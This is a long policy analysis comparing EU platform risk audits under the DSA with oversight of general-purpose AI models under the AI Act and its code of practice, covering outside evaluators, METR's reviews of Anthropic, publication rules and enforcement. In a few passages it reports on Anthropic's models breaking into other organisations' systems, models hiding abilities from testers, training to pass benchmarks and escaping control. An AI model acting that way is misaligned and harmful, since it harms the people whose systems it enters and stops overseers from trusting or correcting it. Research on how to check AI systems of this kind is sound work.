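The companies mainly argued that the audits would make the conversion legally risky. Böswald finds this unconvincing. A platform that drops a measure it helped to design has to devise another and prove that it works, which ought to be riskier than keeping the old one. This holds if the Commission asks for the proof, but otherwise the platform can drop the measure and save money.

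Politics may also have played a part. Böswald points to the closeness between technology executives and the new US administration, which opposed European rules of this kind. Donald Trump took office less than four weeks before the Commission endorsed the conversion, so the timing fits both explanations and we can't use it to tell which mattered more.

As of November 2025, Böswald knew of no consequence for any platform that had left the code or reduced its commitments. Audits had not yet covered the code, and the platforms' own reports were too unclear to show what difference the missing measures made.

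Signing a code has not guaranteed good performance either. Under the older code on hate speech, signatories reviewed 90.4% of reported posts within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, likewise found that platforms' efforts under the disinformation code were very limited in the first half of 2024.

### Meta and xAI

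By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the AI code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations on the safety chapter.

Meta declined to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta also feared that the code would hold back AI in Europe.

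The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 contains no two-day deadline, no six-monthly update and no list of four risks that every provider must assess. But the Act does require tests that reflect the "state of the art", and somebody has to decide what that means. A company that thinks the code asks too much can also propose its own way of meeting Article 55. For Meta, an obvious starting point would be the frontier safety framework it published in February 2025.

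xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It supported the code's aims on safety but called other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Article 56(7) lets companies whose models pose no systemic risk skip the safety commitments and sign only the rest. xAI did the opposite and signed only the safety chapter. Böswald thought it unclear whether the Commission would insist on the whole code. xAI's signature suggests that companies can choose among the code's three chapters but not, as Google did with the disinformation code, among individual measures.

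On systemic risk, xAI therefore has the same status as any other signatory. A few months after it signed, users were making sexual images of real people with Grok, a risk the safety chapter gives as an example. Signing obliged xAI to consider such harm but evidently did not prevent it.

Meta's refusal to sign had no formal consequences before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and Meta has until August 2027 to make older models such as Llama 3.1 405B comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any company under the rules for general-purpose models. The companies it had questioned over that summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed, so signing doesn't prevent the AI Office from questioning a company after an incident.

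### Is refusal costlier, or do companies bargain harder?

Soder and Prović expected the AI code to become the practical route for most companies, because those outside it could face more scrutiny. ALLAI predicted that signatories would face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while other companies would need extensive documentation, independent evaluations and "gap analyses", which compare what a company does with what the code requires.

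Google and Microsoft signed the AI code in the same year that they abandoned fact-checking commitments. They may have expected worse consequences from refusing the AI code, but it also required less of them. Its safety chapter builds on policies that several AI companies already had, whereas fact-checking costs money and angers many politicians and users. A company may sign a code simply because it was going to do most of what the code requires anyway.

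There is better evidence that companies bargained over the AI code. ALLAI complains that after a few open rounds of comment, the AI Office held several closed workshops with model providers, and that the final text draws heavily on the industry's existing practice. Earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, but Soder and Prović note that the final version refers only to an existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect an employee in California.

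The companies didn't get everything they wanted. The experts removed a division of risks into "selected" and "other", which ALLAI had campaigned against because it made fundamental rights look secondary. It's also impossible to tell from the drafts alone which changes the companies obtained and which the experts would have made anyway.

The platforms' behaviour suggests that companies bargain hardest when a promise acquires legal consequences. The platforms accepted a long list of measures in 2022, when nobody outside could hold them to it, and cut the list as the audits approached. AI companies knew from the start that their code would serve as evidence under a binding law, so they had a strong reason to argue before the text was final. Outsiders can count the measures the platforms dropped, but a commitment that an AI company talked the drafters out of in a closed workshop may never have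 appeared in any draft.

How burdensome it is to refuse the AI code depends mainly on how strictly the AI Office judges other ways of showing compliance. If it asked Meta for a gap analysis and rejected a weak one, other companies would learn that staying outside the code means more work. If it accepted a short description of Meta's existing policy, signatories would have reason to question the deadlines they had accepted and Meta had avoided, and some might leave when the code next comes up for revision.

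## Who checks the companies' assessments?

The AI Act has no equivalent of the yearly audit that very large platforms must pay for. The AI code requires its signatories, with some exceptions, to have outside experts test their models. A few AI companies have voluntarily let experts examine much more.

### How a DSA audit works

The platform chooses its auditor, but Article 37 of the DSA sets limits to keep the auditor independent. The firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. A firm that gives the platform tax advice can still audit its risk assessment, because the tax advice isn't related to the matters being audited.

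The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to carry out the audit. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, allow access to its premises and answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the EU's delegated rules on audits, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 duties and the platform has an independent 98% chance of passing each one, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all. A negative opinion could mean that the platform ignored a serious risk to children, or that it left some figures out of a report. The conclusions on individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinion.

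### Paper audits

Platforms published the first audit reports, covering 19 services, in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that each platform and auditor had largely taken its own approach. Neither TikTok's nor YouTube's assessment explained whether its screen time limits help prevent addictive use by children.

Part of the problem is that the auditors had no common standard to apply. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but a DSA auditor has to decide whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The delegated rules contain no standard definitions, methods or datasets for making that judgment. They require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, so the auditor may judge the platform by a measure the platform chose.

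An auditor without a good benchmark can check whether the platform followed its own procedures. It can also decline to judge, since Article 37 allows an auditor to explain why it couldn't reach an opinion. Either way, the result can be a "paper audit", which examines the records of a safeguard without finding out whether the safeguard works. In the earlier example of the bedtime reminder, an auditor might confirm that the platform had identified the risk, approved the reminder and introduced it on time, even if teenagers stayed up just as late.

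Broughton Micova and Enstone (2024), in *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*, expected something like this before the first reports appeared. They argued that platforms treat the reports as a compliance exercise and so have a reason to focus on what they control most closely, such as enforcing their terms of use. They also pointed out that if several platforms hire the same contractor to moderate content, a failure at the contractor affects all of them, a danger that is hard to find by looking at one company at a time.

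Checking procedures still has some value because it can reveal that a whole step is missing. For example, X's published risk reports left out Grok. Even with no benchmark for child safety, an auditor can notice that a platform has added a chatbot without assessing it.

### What the AI code requires instead

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls outside evaluators a key element of assessing and mitigating risk under Article 55(1)(b), although that provision doesn't mention them.

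The actual requirement is in Appendix 3.5 of the AI code. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. A signatory can do without them in two cases:

- **The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.** Among other things, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
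- **The signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one.** The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A signatory that uses either exemption has to justify it in the Model Report.

The second exemption is close to the one proposed by the think tank interface, whose *Position Statement* called for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The first exemption goes further. It makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that experts have just tested, but the company initially decides whether two models are similar enough. A new model could have the same benchmark scores as the old one and still be more likely to get around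 its restrictions.

The code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and mentions 20 business days as enough for most tests. A signatory can't store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could train the next version to pass the same tests. After releasing a model, a signatory must also give some independent evaluators free access to it.

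"Adequate" access is still open to interpretation. Many outside evaluators can only type in questions and read the answers, known as black-box testing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens this to asking a machine whether it is safe, and to doing biology without a microscope. An evaluator who can also examine the model's internal activity is more likely to discover hidden abilities. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, for instance when a model gives a frightening answer but lacks the skill to carry out the plan.

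Even with full access, these evaluators have a narrower job than a DSA auditor. They test the model, but Appendix 3.5 does not require them to check whether the company's acceptance criteria are sensible or whether it has kept its promises under the code. The code leaves much of that to the company's own staff. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, including "risk assurance". Risk assurance resembles internal audit.

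### Who counts as qualified and independent?

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission says evaluators should know the field, be skilled in assessing systemic risks and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts mostly liked the idea but raised some concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October and said its views could still change.

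Financial independence is difficult to define because companies usually choose the evaluators and may pay them. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from one AI company can afford to lose the contract, while one that gets 60% may have to lay off staff. A strict limit on income from a single company would exclude the second evaluator, but it could also make outside testing easier to avoid, because if few evaluators meet the Office's requirements, more signatories can truthfully report that they searched for one and found none.

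The proposed scores would apply to evaluators that companies engage. Experts whom the Commission appoints for its own tests come under separate requirements.

The subject will come up again at the January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The European Commission is asking whether these evaluators need public qualification tiers, and whether a regulator should assign them. It also suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. These measures would resemble the DSA's limits on auditors, and they matter more for evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess.

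### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. The report includes a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The section concludes that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, based on eight claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

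Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

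METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

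Describing the risk as "low" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to pose a higher one, the argument gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas good safeguards might also keep the next model safe.

METR also couldn't check whether the internal report was accurate and complete. A review that METR (2026) published in May shows why that matters. It covered a different section of Anthropic's February report, on automated research. With access to additional non-public material this time, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests.

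The second case concerns the break-ins by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A reviewer who had read only the company's first account could not have known about the fourth incident.

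### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR on 15 October, five days before METR published the misalignment review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

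METR published the first results of high-access work at Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public report could not easily have justified such a specific disagreement.

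The public saw little of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop AI faster. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. In the October review, METR had seen much less and Anthropic had redacted nothing.

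### The designs compared

| | DSA audit | Outside testing under the AI code | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All due diligence duties and code commitments, every year | Systemic risks of a signatory's model, unless an exemption applies | Selected sections of a risk report |
| Skill | Risk management and technical competence | Expertise in the particular risk and in testing models | Specialists in testing advanced models |
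| Independence | Legal limits on fees, other services and length of engagement | AI Office is developing a scoring system | Terms agreed with Anthropic |
| Access | Legal right to relevant data and premises | "Adequate" access, information and time | From a single document to employee-like access |
| Consequence | Platform must respond to recommendations within a month | Results go to the AI Office with the Model Report | Published review, with no legal duty to respond |

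The DSA auditor has the strongest legal position on every point except specialist skill. An auditor has to examine everything from complaint forms to advertising records and can't be an expert in all of it, whereas a biology evaluator can spend the entire engagement on one risk.

But specialist skill doesn't guarantee comparable results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that evaluators' methods are inconsistent and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. Testing the model alone can also miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. AI evaluators are therefore short of common methods, as the platform auditors were in 2024.

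Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The DSA's specific limits on auditors deal with fees and business relationships, so they wouldn't automatically cover friendships, though Article 37 also has a general ban on conflicts of interest.

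Gyges is more persuasive on authority. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But those examiners work for a public authority and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

### Can optional expert testing beat a compulsory audit?

An outside reviewer can probably check a single company's assessment. METR questioned whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, which the first DSA audits mostly failed to do for platforms' safeguards. METR found a counting error, identified weak monitoring and disputed whether the company had crossed a threshold. A general auditor following a checklist could have found the counting error but would have struggled to assess the monitoring or the threshold.

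The comparison makes optional testing look better than it is, though, because it sets one of the best voluntary reviews against an average compulsory one. It also ignores how many companies would volunteer, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to. Suppose ten companies each have one serious flaw. A compulsory audit that detects 20% of such flaws would find two on average. An expert review that detects 70% would find 2.1 on average if three companies volunteered, but only 1.4 if two did.

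More companies have accepted outside review than that pessimistic argument might suggest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Meta had refused to sign the AI code, so a company can reject a legal commitment and still accept some outside review. But the pilot covered only four companies, far short of the DSA's coverage, which no designated platform can opt out of.

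In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet properly audit the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that a company has trained its model to do well on them. This objection also applies to compulsory audits, probably more strongly, because an auditor who must give an opinion every year can't wait for better methods. The objection is weaker for cyber offence, which is easier to test.

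### Does optional checking lapse when it becomes inconvenient?

An AI company could welcome evaluators while their reports are favourable and end the arrangement when they aren't. The platforms' record gives some reason to expect this, since they cut their commitments on disinformation as compulsory audits of those commitments approached.

The few signs of this among AI companies are mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but hasn't done so. The power to order an audit therefore doesn't guarantee that one will happen. This doesn't prove that the trust is avoiding scrutiny, especially as METR was already reviewing parts of the reports.

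After Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, the company gave METR more access, even though closer scrutiny could have been embarrassing. But public concern was intense, and refusing would have looked bad. Anthropic had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A harder test will be whether it gives evaluators similar access once public attention has moved on.

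So far, METR hasn't given Anthropic a strong reason to end the relationship. In its May, October and November reviews, it criticised the evidence but agreed each time that the catastrophic risk in question was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if, a week before a major launch, METR concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. The DSA's auditors have more protection in that situation, because a platform can hire another firm the following year but can't go without an audit.

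Governments could give AI evaluators similar protection by paying them or guaranteeing their access. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how this might work, according to EconoTimes.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois has chosen a third design. A law signed in July 2026 requires only the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. It is the first American state law of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main American providers are also subject to the AI Act, so the AI Office could try to use its powers to request the Illinois audit reports. European regulators might then benefit from audits that EU law doesn't require.

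The Illinois law makes audits mandatory, but auditors will still need a standard to measure companies against. If by 2028 they have no agreed tests for dangers such as loss of control, they may mostly confirm that each developer followed the safety framework it wrote.

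## What can the public see?

Anyone can read a very large platform's risk assessment and its audit after a delay, but only the model's provider and the AI Office have a right to read a Model Report. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content but nothing about the risks they found, and the AI code requires a public summary only in some cases. Outsiders therefore learn about a particular model's risks mostly from documents that its provider chose to publish or that an American state required it to publish.

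### When platforms publish

Article 42(4) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to send its reports to the Commission and its national regulator as soon as it completes them. The public usually has to wait until the audit is done to see them, because the platform's deadline for publishing is "three months after the receipt of each audit report".

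The first platforms had to assess their risks by late August 2023, but the first reports did not appear until 22 November 2024, about 15 months later. Albert (2024) found in *DSA risk assessment reports* that 19 of the 25 designated services had published reports by 4 December. Most of these reports covered September 2022 to August 2023, so some of the events in them were more than two years old when published.

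Confusion about the rules seems to have caused part of this delay. According to the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, platforms had to publish their 2024 assessments in November 2024 but never had to publish their 2023 assessments, because no audit was due in 2023. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published a 2024 assessment, and Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both. Most of the others published the optional 2023 assessment but held back the required 2024 one. A platform that follows the Commission's reading can publish an assessment only about three months old.

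The Commission also expects platforms to publish the extra assessments they make before launching risky features. If X wrote one for Grok, it should appear among the documents X publishes each year.

The published reports are hard to compare. Nearly all of them are PDFs, and Albert found that Snapchat's ran to over 200 pages and LinkedIn's to fewer than 40. A researcher comparing how 19 services rated the same risk has to find each rating by hand. Following one service over time can be difficult too, because, as the European Commission warns on its *DSA brings transparency* page, not all services keep their earlier reports online.

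### What platforms can remove

Article 42(5) lets a platform remove information from its public report if the information is confidential or if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. For example, a video platform could withhold the exact signals its filters use to detect images of child abuse, because offenders would use them to avoid detection. The Commission and the national regulator still get the full report, along with the platform's reasons for each removal.

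The Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. It wants platforms to black out text instead of silently deleting it. A company that calls a passage confidential has to show that few people know the information, that disclosure would cause serious harm, and that its interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. It can't claim confidentiality for a whole report, and the Commission may treat unjustified redactions as a breach of the DSA.

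Before the first reports came out, Jóźwiak (2024), in *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, expected platforms to redact a lot. But only TikTok's and X's reports had visible redactions. Albert suggests that platforms may have wanted to show their work, or that the reports may have been too vague to contain anything worth hiding. Some platforms may also have deleted text without marking it, which only the regulators could discover.

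### The request for X's 2023 report

X sent the Commission its first risk assessment on 14 September 2023. Two weeks later, a journalist tried to get around the delay by asking the Commission for a copy under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission refused. Without examining the report passage by passage, it presumed that releasing it would harm X's commercial interests and, it later added, the Commission's investigation of X.

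The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but can't overrule them. In May 2026, the Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found that the blanket presumption was maladministration, mainly because the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports. By then, X had released a redacted version, and the Commission had rejected the Ombudsman's recommendation to examine the report and release as much as possible. The Commission also said it hadn't contested X's redactions, so it may not challenge a platform's choices despite its strict published rules on redaction.

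The Commission also argued that wanting to check whether a platform obeys the DSA is a private interest, like a defendant's interest in a court case. The Ombudsman reasonably disagreed, since the law exists to protect the public from large-scale harm. But Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that the Commission's internal rules from 2024 formally extend the presumption of secrecy to DSA proceedings in general.

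### Article 78 and the Model Report

Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks". It gives particular protection to trade secrets, investigations and public security. This confidentiality duty applies to the authorities, so a company is still free to publish its own Model Report. The AI code mentions a public link as one way of delivering the report to the AI Office.

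The Commission also keeps its right to issue warnings. If a Model Report showed that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, the Commission could probably alert hospitals without releasing the report.

According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favours companies because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while regulators face a high threshold. This is a bigger problem for the public than for the AI Office, because signatories to the AI code promise to give the Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They make no such promise to the public. Under the DSA, a platform must justify each passage it removes from its public report, but an AI provider has no general duty to publish its report, so it does not have to justify what it withholds.

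A journalist could still ask the Commission for a Model Report, as the journalist in the X case did. The request would probably be even less likely to succeed, because the Ombudsman relied mainly on the DSA's publication requirement, and Article 55 of the AI Act has no such requirement.

### When the AI code requires a public summary

Measure 10.2 of the AI code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to publish "a summarised version" of its Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

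The word "necessary" is open to interpretation. If a company finds that its new model is good at discovering flaws in widely used software, publishing that result seems necessary to mitigate the risk, because it would help other companies prepare. If the same company finds that its model gives useful advice on growing viruses, it could argue that the AI Office and a few biosecurity experts need to know but that the public can't use the information. A critic would reply that publication is necessary to assess the risk properly, because an outside virologist might spot a mistake in the test. The code doesn't resolve this disagreement, and the company makes the first decision about whether to publish.

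One of the code's recitals calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could use this recital to argue that signatories should normally publish, because outside criticism usually improves an assessment.

Even then, a signatory needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The same test can excuse the signatory from outside evaluation. Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline and doesn't require companies to mark what they have removed. ALLAI welcomed the measure because it encourages companies to treat safety as a public commitment, but doubted that people would learn much from redacted or high-level summaries.

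The condition may have a legal explanation. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risk but not to inform the public, and a code can't add duties to the Act. Tying publication to assessment and mitigation keeps the measure within Article 55.

### What AI companies publish in practice

The main developers publish more than the AI Act requires. Their frontier safety frameworks explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough. They often publish a system card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are as a whole.

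The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. Meta did so despite refusing to sign the AI code. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or left unclear who makes the final decision. If a company promises to act on "significant" risk but never defines "significant", outsiders can't check whether it broke the promise.

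The index rated Anthropic's transparency as the best in the industry, partly because the company publishes its models' system prompts (the standing instructions it gives them). But Anthropic still decides which evidence outsiders get to see. After METR saw examples that were missing from the public risk report, it judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than it had seemed.

Other companies have become less open. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, a blog post citing Stanford University's transparency index, says only 30% of the companies covered submitted a transparency report in 2025, down from 74%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and OpenAI dropped from second place in 2023 to sixth. Anthropic didn't submit a report either, so Stanford compiled one. These second-hand figures measure openness in general, so a company can score badly while publishing detailed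 safety tests.

Companies also share some documents only on request. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page has a form for requesting the model documentation the Act requires. The AI code recommends making such documentation public but doesn't require it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What California and New York require

California's legislature considered voluntary reporting too uneven to rely on. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish information that the EU mostly lets them give the regulator privately.

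*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish its safety framework and, by the time it releases a new model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these summaries in a system card. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith.

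New York's RAISE Act has almost the same publication rules as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to explain "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only an explanation of how it "approaches" them. A company that fails to publish a required document in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

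| | DSA | AI code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Every very large platform | Signatories | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| What | Risk assessment results, mitigation measures and audit | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model |
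| When | Within three months of receiving the audit | No deadline | By the model's release |
| Redactions | Reasons go to the regulators | No public explanation required | Company must explain them publicly |
| Full version | Commission and national regulator | AI Office | Company keeps it for five years |

If a large American developer releases a model that is no more dangerous than its last one, the AI code may not require it to publish anything about the model's risks. But California law requires it to publish a summary, which people in Europe can also read.

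The American laws cover fewer models and fewer harms. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the EU's threshold but below theirs. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A company's report can therefore omit discrimination, election manipulation, and cyberattacks that a human hacker closely directs.

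Neither state requires companies to tell the public how they use their models internally. An earlier version of California's bill would have made risk assessments of internally used models public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public therefore learns least about the models that companies don't release, including any they use to build the next generation of models.

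### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

The danger of misuse is the easiest reason to accept for withholding information. A full account of a biology test might include the questions that got past a model's safeguards, and anyone could copy them. Details of how a company guards its model weights would also help a thief. In both cases the company can usually publish the result without the method, for example by reporting that testers defeated the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts but not how they did it.

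AI companies have a stronger trade-secret argument for withholding information than most platforms do. Maienza explains in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that a developer's advantage often lies in how it trains its models. The AI code requires Model Reports to cover material changes in the risk landscape, such as new architectures and new ways of improving capabilities. Those pages would be very valuable to competitors, and publishing them could also speed up the development of dangerous models elsewhere. These concerns justify removing the pages on training, but they rarely justify withholding a finished model's safety test results.

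Candour is harder to weigh. An engineer might tell the AI Office that a test probably missed some of a model's abilities, but leave that doubt out of a document that journalists and opposing lawyers will read. The Commission made a similar argument in the X case, saying that disclosure would undermine its dialogue with platforms. The Ombudsman replied that the law requires platforms to cooperate and they face fines if they don't. That reply works for facts the regulator knows to ask about, but less well for doubts a company could keep to itself without anyone noticing. The DSA deals with the problem by having two versions of each report, and the AI code could do the same, because the need for candour is a reason to withhold the full report but not a summary.

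None of these reasons explains why publication should depend on being "necessary", because Measure 10.2 already lets companies remove anything sensitive.

Regulators can find problems in a confidential report without the public's help. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, partly on the basis of X's risk assessment, almost a year before the public could read it. But confidential supervision depends on the regulator having enough time and expertise. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes the Commission and national regulators spending a year reviewing the platforms' first reports to identify the main risks.

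Before the first risk assessment reports were published, civil society groups argued in CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024) that outsiders could use them to check that an assessment was more than a "tick box" exercise. Outsiders have since largely done so. Because the reports were public, Vergnolle could show that X had left Grok out of its reports. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) describes how the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law identified five gaps by comparing three years of reports.

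Outsiders can often test an AI model themselves, an advantage they lack with platforms. If a company claims publicly that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, a university laboratory can try 1,000 such requests and compare the results. If the claim appears only in a confidential Model Report, the laboratory can still find that the model answers 80 of the 1,000, but it can't tell whether the company knew about the problem, missed it or told the AI Office something false.

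## How does the Commission enforce each law?

By early December 2026, the Commission had fined three platforms under the DSA, two of them for poor risk assessments. It had not fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, although it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act's maximum fine is half the DSA's as a share of turnover, but the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its weights, and test it.

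### What the Commission can demand, order and fine

The Commission follows similar steps under both laws. It asks for information and may then open formal proceedings. If it thinks the company broke the law, it sends preliminary findings, and the company can reply before the final decision. For AI models, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to reply.

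| Power | DSA | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Art. 67 | Art. 91 |
| Inspect offices | Art. 69 | No matching power |
| Examine the product | Access to databases and algorithms (Arts. 69 and 72) | Evaluation of the model (Art. 92) |
| Interim measures | Art. 70 | Art. 5 of Regulation 2026/1755 |
| Make a company's commitments binding | Art. 71 | Art. 93 |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
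| Take the product off the market | Only through a national regulator and a court (Art. 82) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Art. 93) |

For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion under the DSA and €600 million under the AI Act. For a start-up with turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €6 million under the DSA and €15 million under the AI Act. The AI Act's maximum is higher for any company with turnover below €250 million, which could include the developer of a powerful model with few paying customers.

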